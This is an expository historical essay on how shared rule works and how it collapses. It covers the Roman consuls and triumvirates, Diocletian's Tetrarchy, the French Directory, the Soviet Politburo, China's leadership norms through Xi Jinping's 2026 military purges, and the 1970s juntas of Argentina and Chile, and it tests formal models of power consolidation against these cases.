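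The order of events supports the view that the ephors had protected the dual kingship, since the second king lost his independence as soon as they were gone. But the citizen body that elected the ephors had been shrinking for a long time. Aristotle says that the number of citizens had fallen below 1,000, although the land could have supported 30,000 infantry, and Plutarch puts it at no more than 700 by the time of Agis IV. Cleomenes offered land and citizenship to people the old system excluded, so he could attack the ephors with popular support. The main accounts of him are partisan. Plutarch drew on Phylarchus, who admired Cleomenes, and Polybius came from a city that Cleomenes had destroyed.

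### How two consuls shared power

Rome's centuriate assembly, in which richer citizens' votes counted for more, elected two consuls for one-year terms, and either could block the other's acts. Tradition dates the office to 509 BC, but Livy, the main surviving narrator of its early history, wrote almost five centuries later. In his account, larger boards of military tribunes held the consuls' powers in many years between 444 and 367 BC. Many modern historians therefore doubt that Rome regularly had a pair of equal consuls before the 360s.

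The mutual veto mattered mainly in the city. When both consuls were in Rome, they took turns leading, a month at a time. In wartime each usually had his own army and region, which Alexander Hamilton later credited with preventing quarrels. When they had to fight together, they could alternate command daily, as they did before the battle of Cannae in 216 BC, where Hannibal killed nearly 50,000 Romans by Livy's count. Polybius says that Lucius Aemilius Paullus wanted to avoid battle on that ground, and that Gaius Terentius Varro offered battle there on his day in command. Polybius had reason to favor Paullus, his patron's grandfather, but alternating command was dangerous whichever consul was right.

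A consul in the field had almost absolute power over his soldiers, according to Polybius, but he depended on others for nearly everything else. The Senate decided whether his army received grain, clothing and pay. It could extend his command or send a successor when his year ended, and it granted the money for a triumph, the victory parade many commanders wanted most. The people ratified or rejected his treaties and held him to account for his conduct when he left office. Tribunes could veto his acts in the city. An ambitious consul therefore had little to gain from attacking his colleague, who would soon be out of office anyway.

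The short term also allowed ambitious men to wait. A noble who left office in December could hope to influence the next consuls, govern a province or stand again later. In the junta model, an expelled member gets nothing ever again, so the model overstates what was at stake in a normal consular year.

In an emergency the Romans could suspend the equality between their two consuls. A consul, usually on the Senate's advice, named a dictator, who had authority over both consuls and could choose a deputy but not a colleague. The dictator had to resign when he finished his task or after six months, whichever came first. The Romans appointed dozens of dictators up to 202 BC, many of them only to hold an election or a religious ceremony. Ancient historians record none of these dictators using the office to become permanent ruler.

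The limit on a dictator's term failed when men used armies to take the office. Lucius Cornelius Sulla revived the dictatorship in 82 BC after winning a civil war and held it with no fixed end, though he later resigned. Julius Caesar became dictator for eleven days in 49 BC, for ten years in 46 BC and for life in February 44 BC. Consuls, tribunes and the Senate could still act against earlier dictators who overstayed, but Sulla and Caesar had already defeated the people who might have made them leave.

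### How the consular check failed

Caesar shared the consulship of 59 BC with a political enemy, Marcus Calpurnius Bibulus. Caesar proposed a law to distribute public land, partly to the veterans of the general Pompey. Bibulus tried to block it, and a crowd that included Pompey's supporters drove him from the Forum and broke the bundles of rods that symbolised his authority. The biographer Suetonius writes that when Bibulus complained in the Senate the next day, nobody dared to propose any action. Bibulus stayed home for the rest of the year, issuing notices that the omens were unfavourable, and people joked that the consuls were Julius and Caesar.

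Bibulus's veto was still legally valid, and his omens may have been too, which gave Caesar's opponents grounds to challenge the year's legislation for a decade. But a veto works only if people obey it or somebody enforces it. The assembly passed the law he had tried to stop, and the Senate was too frightened to defend him. An outside enforcer does little for the weaker colleague if the stronger one can intimidate it or win it over.

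A tribune's law then gave Caesar a reward much larger than the consulship itself. He received northern Italy and Illyricum for five years with three legions, and the Senate added southern Gaul and a fourth legion. Such commands grew out of a practice, begun in 327 BC, of sometimes letting a commander keep his army after his year in office so that he could finish a campaign. As Rome's wars moved further away, these extensions became longer, and a former consul could have far more soldiers than either of the consuls in Rome. The one-year limit and the veto still applied to the consuls, but they no longer commanded most of the soldiers.

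In 88 BC the assembly transferred Sulla's command in the East to a rival. Sulla, who was then consul and had his fellow consul's support, led six legions against Rome. The soldiers followed him, although Appian, a historian of the second century AD, says that all but one of his senior officers refused. An older explanation for the soldiers' loyalty is that landless recruits had become clients of the generals who promised them farms. Historians now dispute how common this was, but in 88 BC the soldiers' support was enough for Sulla to overturn the assembly's vote.

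In 52 BC the consulship briefly had one holder. Street violence had prevented elections, and after the murder of the politician Publius Clodius a mob burned down the Senate house. The Senate made Pompey sole consul on the proposal of Bibulus, who preferred a sole consul to a dictator. Pompey restored order with troops and after some months chose his father-in-law as colleague. This was not consolidation, because Pompey did not become sole ruler that year. But he lost almost no power by adding a colleague, since he kept his provinces in Spain and their legions, which he governed through deputies while staying near Rome.

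### Augustus and his colleagues

Caesar's adopted son Octavian won the last of the civil wars in 30 BC and took the name Augustus three years later. He preserved the consulship and held it himself every year until 23 BC, always with a colleague. After that, he usually left both consulships to others. In 22 BC a crowd demanded that he become dictator, and he refused.

In 27 BC the Senate gave Augustus a group of provinces that held most of the legions, and he repeatedly renewed this command. From 23 BC he also had authority over other governors and, without being a tribune, a tribune's power to veto and propose laws. He used his own money to provide land and bonuses for discharged soldiers, and candidates he supported won elections. In an account of his achievements that he left for publication after his death, he wrote that he had more influence than anyone but no more legal power than his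 colleagues in each office. This was true of the consulship, but his power came from a combination of other powers that none of his fellow consuls held.

The historian Tacitus, a consul about a century after Augustus, observed that the offices had kept their old names. Cassius Dio, also a consul, called the settlement a monarchy. Romans went on appointing consuls until AD 541, more than five centuries after the two consuls had lost control of the state, so the survival of the office is a poor guide to when single rule began. That date is debatable because Augustus was the only man with a large army from 30 BC but took several years to arrange his legal position.

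### The pact of Caesar, Pompey and Crassus

The First Triumvirate, as historians call it, was an alliance rather than an office. Livius' *First Triumvirate* describes a private agreement whose members wanted to bypass the Senate and help each other. Pompey, Rome's most successful general, needed land for his veterans and approval of his settlement of the East. Marcus Licinius Crassus, who was very rich, wanted better terms for his allies in the business class. Caesar wanted the consulship and then a command. Each got what he wanted, and Pompey married Caesar's daughter Julia. Wasson's *First Triumvirate* dates the three men's dominance of Roman politics from 60 to 53 BC.

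Caesar, Pompey and Crassus nearly fell out, but they renewed their pact in 56 BC. Pompey and Crassus became consuls for 55 BC and then received five-year commands in Spain and Syria, while Caesar's command in Gaul was extended by five years. Each partner now had a province and an army. Julia, Caesar's daughter and Pompey's wife, died in 54 BC. The next year, Crassus took seven legions across the Euphrates to fight the Parthians, who destroyed most of his army near Carrhae and killed him.

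Plutarch thought that the loss of Crassus mattered more than anything else. He says that Caesar and Pompey had treated each other more or less fairly because they feared Crassus, and calls Crassus by the Greek word for an athlete who waits out a round to fight the winner. This is an ancient version of the claim that three rulers can be stable where two cannot, but with a different mechanism. In Plutarch's account, the two strongest avoid a fight because the winner would be exposed to the third man, not because a plotter fears his partner.

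In 52 BC Pompey still supported a law that would let Caesar stand for the consulship without coming to Rome, but he then moved closer to Caesar's enemies in the Senate, who wanted Caesar to give up his army before he could take office again. By the end of 50 BC Caesar had about ten experienced legions, while Pompey had seven in Spain and could raise others in Italy. Appian reports that the Senate voted by 370 to 22 for both men to disarm. The vote had no effect, because one of the consuls ignored it and asked Pompey to defend Rome, neither commander would disarm first, and the Senate had no force of its own to guarantee that both would.

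Caesar invaded Italy in January 49 BC with one legion, defeated Pompey at Pharsalus in August 48 BC and became the only ruler. A group of senators murdered him in March 44 BC, a month after he became dictator for life.

### The triumvirate of 43 BC

After Caesar's murder, one of his generals, Mark Antony, was the strongest man in Rome. Octavian, who was eighteen when Caesar died, raised an army from Caesar's veterans and joined the war against Antony, who lost at Modena in April 43 BC. Livius' *Second Triumvirate* describes how Octavian then demanded the consulship and surprised everyone by allying with Antony, whom he had helped to defeat. According to World History Encyclopedia's *Second Triumvirate*, the Senate first refused to make him consul but reversed its decision after his soldiers entered the chamber with swords in hand.

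Octavian, Antony and Marcus Aemilius Lepidus, a governor with a large army, met near Bononia in the autumn of 43 BC. A law of 27 November gave the three almost unlimited power for five years, and they later extended it for another five. They used this power to kill hundreds of opponents and seize their property. In 42 BC Antony and Octavian defeated Caesar's murderers, Brutus and Cassius, at Philippi.

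Under the military bargain Appian describes, Lepidus was to keep three legions and give four to Antony and three to Octavian, so that those two would each have twenty for the war. This implies that Antony had started with about sixteen legions, Octavian with about seventeen, and Lepidus with ten.

| | Lepidus | Antony | Octavian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legions before the bargain | 10 | 16 | 17 |
| Legions after the bargain | 3 | 20 | 20 |

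Any two partners together had more legions than the third, both before and after the bargain. But before it, Octavian or Antony would have needed a lead of more than ten legions over the other to have more than both colleagues combined, and afterwards a lead of more than three was enough. Lepidus gave up much of the military strength that made him useful as a balance between them. The figures are only a rough guide, because Appian wrote almost two centuries later and legions varied greatly in size and quality.

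Octavian and Antony came close to war in 40 BC, when Antony besieged the port of Brundisium. Their soldiers, many of whom had served together under Caesar, were unwilling to fight one another and pressed for a settlement. The commanders divided the empire between west and east, left Africa to Lepidus, and sealed the agreement with Antony's marriage to Octavian's sister. The soldiers acted as an outside enforcer, but only because they opposed this particular war.

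Lepidus lost power in 36 BC. He had brought an army from Africa to help Octavian take Sicily from Pompey's son Sextus. After the victory he took over many of the defeated troops, which gave him 22 legions according to Appian, and demanded the island. Octavian entered his camp and appealed to the soldiers, who began to change sides. Lepidus lost his army and his place in the triumvirate, though Octavian let him live and remain chief priest. Antony, who was campaigning against the Parthians that year, did not intervene.

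Octavian kept the army and the territory. Antony later complained about this, according to Plutarch, and about Octavian's refusal to share Sicily. The triumvirate's legal term ended, probably at the end of 33 BC, and Octavian had the state declare war on Queen Cleopatra of Egypt, Antony's ally and lover. He defeated Antony and Cleopatra at Actium in 31 BC, and both killed themselves the next year.

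### Were three partners safer than two?

The triumvirates fit the junta model in one respect. In both, members went to war with each other for supreme power only after one of the three was gone. The trios of 60 BC and 43 BC each lasted about seven years, and the remaining pairs, Caesar and Pompey and later Octavian and Antony, stayed at peace for about four more. On the model's assumptions, the stronger member of a pair should attack at once, but both wars came years later. The model also implies that a balanced trio should not lose a member to a colleague, which the removal of Lepidus appears to contradict.

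The pact of Caesar, Pompey and Crassus is a weak test of the model because their relative power changed so much. Caesar went from four legions to about ten, and his army gained years of experience. If Crassus had not died at Carrhae, Caesar might eventually have outweighed both colleagues, or they might have joined forces to stop him. The partners also had a common opponent in the Senate, and until 55 BC neither Pompey nor Crassus had a provincial army. Their alliance held together partly because each could supply what the others lacked, but in the model there is only one kind of power, which is better shared among fewer people.

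Judged by the number of soldiers enrolled under him, Lepidus was strong in 36 BC, and Octavian should have had trouble removing him. But he was very weak if we count only the soldiers who would follow him in a crisis. The second measure explains the outcome better, but nobody could have applied it with confidence until the soldiers had chosen. An observer who calculates each man's power from the result can make a model fit almost any coup.

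*Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) has a model that suits this case better. Its rulers are selfish and far-sighted, as in the junta model, but victory is uncertain. An attacker of strength *a* beats a defender of strength *d* with probability *a*^α/(*a*^α + *d*^α), where a higher α makes the stronger side more likely to win. A ruler can also attack one colleague while the third decides whether to join in or wait.

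These changes make stable trios rare. If three rulers are almost equal, any two of them gain by attacking the third, despite knowing they will then fight each other, because each has a reasonable chance of winning both rounds, unlike the weaker partner in the junta model. Polborn and Polborn find stability only for some unequal distributions of power and intermediate values of α. They present the fall of Lepidus as a typical case in which the two strongest are closely matched, one attacks the much weaker third, and the other stays out.

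Suppose the three hold 46, 44 and 10 percent of the power, and α is 1.5. This trio is stable in the junta model. But by Polborn and Polborn's formula, the strongest man raises his expected share from 46 to about 47 percent by attacking the weakest and then fighting the second man. If the second man waits, his expected share rises from 44 to about 52 percent, compared with about 51 percent if he helps the weakest, because he avoids the first fight and has a small chance of facing the weakest man in the second.

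That result assumes that a winner does not become stronger by taking over the loser's forces, an assumption that was false in 36 BC. Polborn and Polborn leave this complication for later work. If the winner does take over those forces, the second man faces an opponent with 56 percent, and his own expected share falls to about 41 percent, so waiting is worse for him than peace. On these numbers Antony should have tried to save Lepidus, and his later complaints suggest that he came to see the danger. But he was far away with an army in difficulty, so he may have had no real choice, and Lepidus had started the quarrel by claiming Sicily.

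The model can also account for the delay before the last war. If fighting destroys part of the prize, two evenly matched survivors may prefer peace, because a war between them would be long and destroy much of it. In one of Polborn and Polborn's examples, this makes the original trio less secure, because the second man no longer expects to be next and so lets the strongest remove the weakest. The destructiveness of war could explain why Lepidus fell and why Antony and Octavian waited to fight each other, but the historical record would look the same if they had waited for some other reason.

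Rome's two triumvirates differed in legal form but ended in much the same way. Suess (2025) points out in *Rome's Second Triumvirate* that the pact of 60 BC was a secret alliance, while that of 43 BC had a formal basis in Roman law. Both ended in civil war after a similar length of time. The law of 43 BC gave the partners powers over everybody else, but it created no court or assembly that could protect them from one another.

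### Diocletian's four emperors

The Roman Empire returned to shared rule on a larger scale three centuries later. Between 235 and 284, soldiers made and killed emperors every few years, often because a distant frontier army wanted an emperor of its own. Diocletian took power in 284 and soon made a fellow officer, Maximian, his co-emperor. In 293 they added two junior emperors, Constantius and Galerius, and historians call the four the Tetrarchy, or rule of four. The seniors held the title Augustus and the juniors Caesar. Each commanded troops in a different part of the empire, and marriages tied the juniors to the seniors.

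The four Tetrarchs were not equals, since the Caesars were subordinates and Maximian, though an Augustus, generally deferred to Diocletian. Under the junta model, four nearly equal rulers would immediately become three, yet these four worked together for twelve years, most likely because of Diocletian's authority. Fighting on the frontiers and against rebels also kept all four commanders busy, and the Caesars could expect promotion if they waited.

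On 1 May 305, the senior emperors, Diocletian and Maximian, abdicated. Constantius and Galerius succeeded them, and Severus and Maximinus became the new Caesars. The Christian writer Lactantius, who hated Galerius for persecuting Christians, claims that Galerius bullied Diocletian into retiring and chose both new Caesars. Other evidence suggests that Diocletian had planned to retire, and historians still disagree about how much of the scheme was his own. Constantius's son Constantine and Maximian's son Maxentius were both adults, but neither was chosen.

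Constantius died at York in July 306, and his soldiers proclaimed Constantine emperor. Maxentius seized Rome a few months later and brought his father out of retirement. Severus marched against them, but his troops deserted and he died in captivity. Diocletian attended a conference in 308 that made another officer, Licinius, an Augustus. Diocletian would not return to power, and the settlement did not hold. At one point in 310, at least six men claimed to be emperor.

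The Tetrarchy had a rule for replacing its members, but it failed at the first unexpected death. In Sparta each house had its own heir, and the citizens and ephors could settle a disputed claim. The emperors had no body to settle such disputes. Soldiers preferred the son of a commander they knew, and the surviving emperors could only accept the soldiers' choice or fight. Once Diocletian had retired, none of them had enough authority to make the others comply.

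The number of rulers then fell through war and natural death. Galerius died in 311. Constantine defeated Maxentius outside Rome in 312, and Licinius defeated Maximinus in 313. Constantine and Licinius shared the empire for the next eleven years, during which they fought one war and reached a settlement that gave Constantine more territory. Constantine defeated Licinius in a second war in 324 and had him killed the next year. The handover of 305 replaced rulers lawfully, the arrangement broke down in the years after 306, and consolidation was not complete until Constantine's victory in 324.

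When Constantine died in 337, three of his sons divided the empire. Within three years, the eldest died invading his youngest brother's territory. The two survivors ruled side by side for a decade, longer than the three members of either triumvirate had shared power, until a rebel officer overthrew one of them.

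## Case histories of directories, party leaderships and juntas

Diocletian's successors fought because no outside body could settle disputes among them. Several modern committees that ruled without dependable elections faced the same problem, but they had detailed rules about voting, vacancies and terms of office. Some of those rules held for years and others failed almost at once. In each case, much depended on who appointed officials, who commanded the soldiers and police, and whether anyone could safely oppose the leading member.

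### The French Directory

The men who wrote France's constitution of 1795 had lived through the Terror, when Maximilien Robespierre and the Committee of Public Safety dominated the government, and courts sent thousands to the guillotine. They gave executive power to five directors. The lower house, the Council of Five Hundred, listed ten candidates for each seat, and the upper house, the Council of Ancients, chose one. The directors decided by majority vote and took three-month turns presiding.

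One director had to leave every year and could not return for five years. During the first four years, the directors drew lots to decide which of the original five would go, so the majority could not lawfully choose who left, and the director selected could not lawfully stay. The two councils filled the empty seat, which prevented the remaining directors from dividing its powers among themselves.

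The directors appointed ministers, generals and the government's agents in the provinces. No director could command troops in person while in office or for two years afterwards, but there was no comparable rule to prevent generals from becoming rulers.

The constitution also provided no way to resolve a dispute between the directors and the councils. The directors could not veto laws or call early elections, and the councils could remove a director only by putting him on trial. Voters replaced a third of the councils each spring, so a new dispute could arise every year.

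The elections of 1797 brought many royalists and conservatives into the legislative councils. Étienne-François Letourneur left the Directory by lot, and the councils replaced him with François Barthélemy, who sympathised with the new majority. Another director, Lazare Carnot, wanted to compromise with it. The other three, Paul Barras, Jean-François Reubell and Louis-Marie de La Révellière-Lépeaux, feared a return of the monarchy. On 4 September they had troops occupy Paris under General Augereau, whom Napoleon Bonaparte had sent from Italy. The soldiers arrested Barthélemy, but Carnot escaped. The intimidated councils then annulled the elections in about half the country and expelled more than 170 deputies.

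Three members had expelled the other two, as the junta model predicts for five members of nearly equal power. But the three didn't gain larger shares of power, because the councils filled both seats within days. The three seem to have acted mainly to save the republic, and perhaps their own lives.

The directors interfered again in 1798, when they had the councils exclude more than a hundred newly elected deputies, most of them on the left. In June 1799 the councils retaliated by annulling one director's election on a technicality, a year after he had taken his seat, and pressing two more into resigning. By then three directors had left office by drawing lots and five had been forced out in coups.

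One of the new directors, Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès, wanted a different constitution, but amending the existing one lawfully took nine years. He looked for a general to help him and settled on Bonaparte, who had returned from Egypt in October 1799. On 9 November Sieyès and his ally Roger Ducos resigned, Barras was pressured into resigning, and soldiers held the remaining two directors in their palace. The next day soldiers drove the Five Hundred from their hall. A remnant of the councils then named Bonaparte, Sieyès and Ducos provisional consuls.

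These three were formally equal for only a few weeks. Bonaparte rejected Sieyès's plan for a largely ceremonial head of state with two consuls beneath him, one for home affairs and one for foreign affairs. The constitution of December 1799 made Bonaparte First Consul for ten years, with sole power to appoint and dismiss ministers and officers. The second and third consuls, Jean-Jacques Cambacérès and Charles-François Lebrun, could write their opinions in a register, after which the First Consul could decide alone. So the Consulate was no longer a collegial executive, although three men still had the title of consul. Bonaparte became consul for life in 1802 and emperor in 1804.

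The French Directory gives little support to the idea that one member of a college gradually overpowers the rest. Barras was the only director to serve throughout, and he ended in retirement. An outsider took over after the directors had repeatedly used soldiers and annulled elections to settle disputes, which left few people willing to defend the Directory. War and a ruined currency also weakened it, so nobody can say how long the same five-man design would have lasted in a calmer country.

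### Stalin and the Politburo

In the Soviet Union, the leader who emerged was already a member of the collective leadership. When illness began to force Vladimir Lenin out of politics in 1922, the Communist Party's Politburo had seven full members, each with one vote. Leon Trotsky headed the Red Army, Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev led the party in the two largest cities, and Joseph Stalin had just become general secretary.

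Stalin's office chose or recommended the party's provincial secretaries. The secretaries influenced who went to party congresses, which elected the Central Committee, which in turn elected the Politburo. The historian Robert Daniels called this a circular flow of power. In theory the Central Committee could remove Stalin, but its members increasingly owed their careers to him.

Lenin had recommended in writing that the party replace Stalin as general secretary. When leading members discussed the note in May 1924, after Lenin's death, Zinoviev and Kamenev helped Stalin keep the post because they feared Trotsky more. Trotsky lost control of the army in January 1925. Zinoviev and Kamenev then turned against Stalin, but the party congress that December backed him by 559 votes to 65. They allied with Trotsky the following year, and all three lost their Politburo seats. Stalin next defeated Nikolai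 Bukharin, Alexei Rykov and Mikhail Tomsky, who had helped him beat the others. By the end of 1930 he was the only member of the 1922 Politburo still in it.

Stalin's successive removal of his rivals resembles Tullock's series of purges and Svolik's model of gradual accumulation far more than the junta model of Acemoglu and colleagues. Zinoviev and Kamenev did not foresee that they would be next, whereas the patient junta members in that model would have. The Politburo also did not shrink, because Stalin's supporters took the empty seats, but fewer of its members could act independently of him.

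At this stage, Stalin's opponents mostly lost in votes by people his office had helped to promote, and armed force mattered less. Trotsky never used the army against his rivals, and soon after he lost command of it, the post passed to Kliment Voroshilov, an old associate of Stalin's. The political police did break up opposition meetings and printing presses.

The Politburo then fell into disuse. According to *Stalin as Prime Minister* (2019), it met seven or eight times a month on average in 1930, but at most once a month in 1936, and not at all in three months of that year. Small informal groups of leaders made the decisions, which appeared as Politburo resolutions whether or not the Politburo had met, so an outsider reading only the resolutions would not have noticed the change. The timing fits Boix and Svolik's expectation that a leader abandons a council once his allies can no longer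 threaten him.

*Coalition Formation in Nondemocracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2007) reports that of the 40 members appointed to the Soviet Politburo between 1919 and 1952, only 12 were still alive at the end of that period. Eleven of them kept top positions after Stalin died in March 1953. The twelfth, Grigory Petrovsky, was the only person in those 33 years who left the Politburo and survived.

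| Fate of the 28 who died | Number |
|---|---|
| Execution on the Politburo's decision | 17 |
| Suicide | 2 |
| Death in prison just after arrest | 1 |
| Assassination | 1 |
| Other deaths (by subtraction) | 7 |

These figures reflect what Stalin did with single rule more than how he reached it, because the executions began only in 1936, when he had already dominated the party for several years. They are therefore weaker evidence than they seem for the junta model's assumption that an expelled member loses everything. In the 1920s a defeated leader usually lost his post but could often get a lesser one if he recanted, though Trotsky went into exile. If Zinoviev had known in 1924 that defeat would mean death, he might have been more careful about whom he helped.

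### Soviet collective leadership after 1953

Stalin's heirs shared out his powers. Georgy Malenkov became prime minister, Nikita Khrushchev ran the party secretariat, and Lavrenty Beria took charge of a merged interior ministry that included the secret police and had its own troops. All three sat on the Presidium, as the Politburo was called from 1952 to 1966.

Beria was probably the most dangerous of them, and his colleagues acted first. Because his men guarded the Kremlin, Khrushchev and Malenkov had army officers, including Marshal Georgy Zhukov, arrest him at a meeting on 26 June 1953. He was shot that December. His colleagues then put the security police under closer party supervision, and no one who later lost a struggle within the leadership was executed. Acemoglu and colleagues see the episode as support for their model. In their numerical example of a five-member Politburo, the strongest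 member dies and the second strongest is then removed.

Khrushchev became first secretary in September 1953 and, like Stalin, used the secretariat to promote provincial officials, many of whom entered the Central Committee in 1956. In June 1957 seven of the eleven full members of the Presidium voted to remove him. He replied that only the Central Committee, which had elected him, could do so. Zhukov supplied military aircraft to bring its members to Moscow, and the head of the security police also helped. The Central Committee overturned the vote and expelled Malenkov, Vyacheslav Molotov and Lazar Kaganovich from the leadership. Molotov became ambassador to Mongolia. Malenkov was sent to manage a power station and Kaganovich an industrial plant, both far from Moscow.

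The Central Committee acted here as an outside enforcer by overruling most of the ruling group. It was hardly neutral, since Khrushchev, the man it protected, had promoted many of its members. Its decision left him stronger. Within four months he dismissed Zhukov, whose help had shown how much he depended on the army, and in 1958 he became prime minister as well.

But Khrushchev threatened the positions of the officials who had saved him. In 1961 he introduced a rule that forced regular turnover on party committees, and in 1962 he split most provincial party organisations in two, one for industry and one for agriculture, so many secretaries lost half their responsibilities. Leonid Brezhnev and other colleagues quietly sounded out Central Committee members about removing him. The head of the security police, Vladimir Semichastny, joined them, so Khrushchev could not count on his own guards.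 The Presidium confronted him on 13 October 1964, and the next day the Central Committee accepted his resignation without a debate. It also decided that nobody should again lead both the party and the government. Brezhnev became party leader and Alexei Kosygin became head of government.

Stalin and Khrushchev both controlled appointments, so that control cannot explain why only Stalin became impossible to remove. A promoted official has reason to support his patron only while he expects the patron to leave him in place. Stalin could also rely on police who answered to him, whereas the police chief joined the plot against Khrushchev in 1964. Losing had also become much less dangerous, and Khrushchev lived on a state pension until 1971. Colleagues are more willing to join a plot if they expect a pension rather than execution should it fail, and a leader who expects a pension if he is removed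 has less reason to fight.

A simpler explanation may be that everyone on the Presidium had lived under Stalin, and few of them can have wanted another leader like him. If that fear held the leadership together, the protection it gave would weaken as members who had not known Stalin joined. Brezhnev did gather power over the next decade, but he never made his colleagues as helpless as Stalin's had been.

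### China's norms of shared leadership

China's leaders also tried to prevent a second dictator after Mao Zedong's long and violent personal rule, which ended with his death in 1976. Mao had purged Deng Xiaoping twice. Shirk (2018), in *China in Xi's "New Era"*, describes how Deng blamed the disasters of Mao's rule on the concentration of power rather than on Mao himself. Deng and his colleagues introduced fixed terms, term limits and retirement ages, held regular meetings of the party's leading bodies and handed much of economic policy to the government. When Jiang Zemin retired as general secretary in 2002, he was, by Shirk's account, the first ruler of a communist state to leave office other than by death or a coup.

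Yet the most important rules were unwritten. The constitution limited the state president to two terms, but the presidency was the weakest of the three top offices, and no document set a term limit or a retirement age for the general secretary or the Politburo. Leaders changed the customary retirement age to get rid of rivals. In 1997 Jiang used a limit of 70 to remove Qiao Shi from the leadership but exempted himself, though he was 71. In 2002 the limit became 68, which removed Li Ruihuan.

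Fewsmith (2021), in *Balances, Norms and Institutions*, argues that scholars had mistaken such customs for institutions, since China had no third party to enforce them. In practice, other powerful people limited a leader by controlling posts he needed. In the 1980s, conservative veterans held the State Planning Commission and the party's Propaganda Department. Zhao Ziyang, the prime minister, could not choose the commission's head, and Hu Yaobang, the party's general secretary, could not control the department. Fewsmith points out that such balances shift when people die or fall from power.

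The army followed a similar pattern. Its highest command is the Central Military Commission, a party committee with a state counterpart of almost identical membership. When Jiang became general secretary in 1989, two brothers with long army careers, Yang Shangkun and Yang Baibing, kept him from building any support there until Deng purged them in 1992. Jiang later constrained his own successor in much the same way, by staying on as chairman of the commission until 2004 and installing two vice-chairmen, Xu Caihou and Guo Boxiong. Hu Jintao, general secretary from 2002 to 2012, never managed to appoint his own followers to those two positions.

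Hu did not choose his colleagues in the party leadership. Just before he took office, the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top leadership group, grew from seven seats to nine, and Jiang's protégés took both new seats. Fewsmith concludes that Jiang may have been stronger after he retired than before. Collective leadership under Hu therefore resulted partly from Jiang's continuing power, not only from agreement among equals.

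### How Xi Jinping ended them

Xi Jinping succeeded Hu in 2012 and, unlike Hu, took over the military commission at once. In his first term he used the party's disciplinary body to bring down six powerful figures, whom he also accused of plotting to seize power. They included Xu and Guo, the generals through whom Jiang had kept his hold on the army. By late 2017 the same campaign had punished almost 1.4 million party members. Shirk contrasts Xi with Hu, who had let senior colleagues run their own areas and build their own networks of supporters.

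Xi also took charge of appointments. In 2007 and 2012 the Central Committee had held straw polls on candidates for the leadership, and Xi is widely believed to have become Hu's successor because he outpolled his main rival in 2007. In 2017 he replaced the polls with interviews, many of which he conducted himself. He named no successor that year, and in March 2018 the legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency.

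Some of the old customs outlasted Xi's first term. In 2017 the party still applied the retirement age of 68, even to his close ally Wang Qishan, and the Standing Committee still included people linked to Jiang and Hu. Shirk suggests that Xi kept these customs to avoid a backlash from officials who resented losing their powers of patronage. In 2022 Xi began a third term as general secretary at 69 and filled the Standing Committee with his allies.

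Specialists did not predict this. Svolik's model describes how a leader escapes his allies' control, yet while Xi was still heir apparent, Svolik wrote that Xi would be expected to serve no more than two terms and to answer to the party's institutions. Fewsmith quotes the passage to show how convincing the customs had looked. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether rules restrain a leader or he has not yet tried to break them.

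### The old-guard argument

Andrew Leber, Christopher Carothers and Matthew Reichert offer an explanation for why the restraint failed when it did. As The World summarises their argument, a new leader is less likely to overturn power-sharing if retired leaders and party elders can still oversee him. They have loyal subordinates, long experience and, in some systems, a formal role, but they can restrain him only if they trust one another enough to act together.

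The three scholars compared China's three changes of leader after Mao. Elders had checked Hu in his early years. By 2012, many of them were old or retired, and Hu left office too unpopular and weak to check Xi in the same way. The Diplomat's *The End of Senior Politics in China* (2022) likewise calls Xi the first leader since 1978 not constrained by powerful elders. On this account, Xi's purges resulted from his concentrated power rather than causing it.

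That order of events is open to dispute. In Shirk's account, Xi used the anti-corruption campaign to eliminate rivals and demolish their networks, in which case the purges helped to create his power. Both accounts could be partly right if the absence of strong elders let him begin and each purge made the next one easier. Comparing three successions in one country cannot separate these possibilities, particularly since Hu and Xi differed in many ways besides the strength of their elders, and Xi may simply have been more ambitious.

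This argument and Fewsmith's evidence together suggest that elders who weaken their successor too much may leave no one able to restrain the leader after him. Jiang restrained Hu so thoroughly that Hu could not place his own people in key positions, so when Hu retired, he had few followers with whom to restrain Xi. Elders can also do harm while they still have influence. Shirk notes that people blamed Jiang's interference in appointments for growing corruption under Hu.

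An elder's power also differs from an elected assembly's because it belongs to a particular person and declines as that person ages. Jiang was 86 when Xi took office. No rule required anyone to replace an elder who died, so a leader who wanted to escape oversight could wait for the elders to weaken or die.

### China's military commission in 2026

The Central Military Commission had seven members when it was formed in 2022, with Xi as chairman. Five have since lost their places. Free Press Journal's *Xi Jinping Cleanses High Command* names them as Li Shangfu, He Weidong, Miao Hua, Liu Zhenli and Zhang Youxia. Zhang had been the most senior officer after Xi, and their families had known each other since the revolution. The authorities began investigating him and Liu on 24 January 2026 and accused them of corruption and forming factions. AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme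 military command body* (2026) reported that the two lost their seats on the state commission on 28 August.

This left Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a general who oversees discipline in the armed forces. On 29 October the Central Committee promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026). It announced no one for the five empty seats, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color's *China eleva al Politburó al único militar que permanece junto a Xi* (2026). At the same meeting, the committee set the next party congress for the second half of 2027 and gave no sign of a successor to Xi, who is 73.

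The commission was never a group of equals, because its chairman commands the other members, so it is a poor test of the junta model's prediction that a pair soon becomes one ruler. Its state in 2026 is better evidence of how far Xi has personalised power. He has removed almost the entire high command and left the seats empty, which Hu could not have done with even one vice-chairman.

A leader whom nobody can remove can still find a party of more than 100 million members hard to control, so the purges do not show that Xi's orders are always carried out. All five men had joined the 2022 commission under his leadership, so either he misjudged them or he came to distrust people he had once trusted. ABC Color also reports that in a speech published in October he complained that officials ignored some directives or applied them wrongly.

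### The juntas of Argentina and Chile

Unlike Hu Jintao's colleagues, the members of a junta usually command troops. In *The Politics of Dictatorship*, Frantz and Ezrow (2011) argue that this makes it easier for colleagues to unseat military rulers than party leaders or personal dictators. Belonging to the same organisation also helps officers coordinate against a leader, whereas a personal dictator picks his own subordinates, who compete for his favour. Argentina and Chile both had juntas of service commanders in the 1970s, but the two juntas divided power differently.

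| | Argentina, 1976–1983 | Chile, 1973–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Commanders of the army, navy and air force | Commanders of the army, navy, air force and national police |
| Presidency | The junta chose the president and could dismiss him | Augusto Pinochet, the army commander, held executive power from 1974 |
| Civil appointments | The three services shared out ministries and provinces | Pinochet appointed ministers and governors |
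| Force | Each service kept its own command | Each service kept its own command, but the secret police reported to Pinochet |
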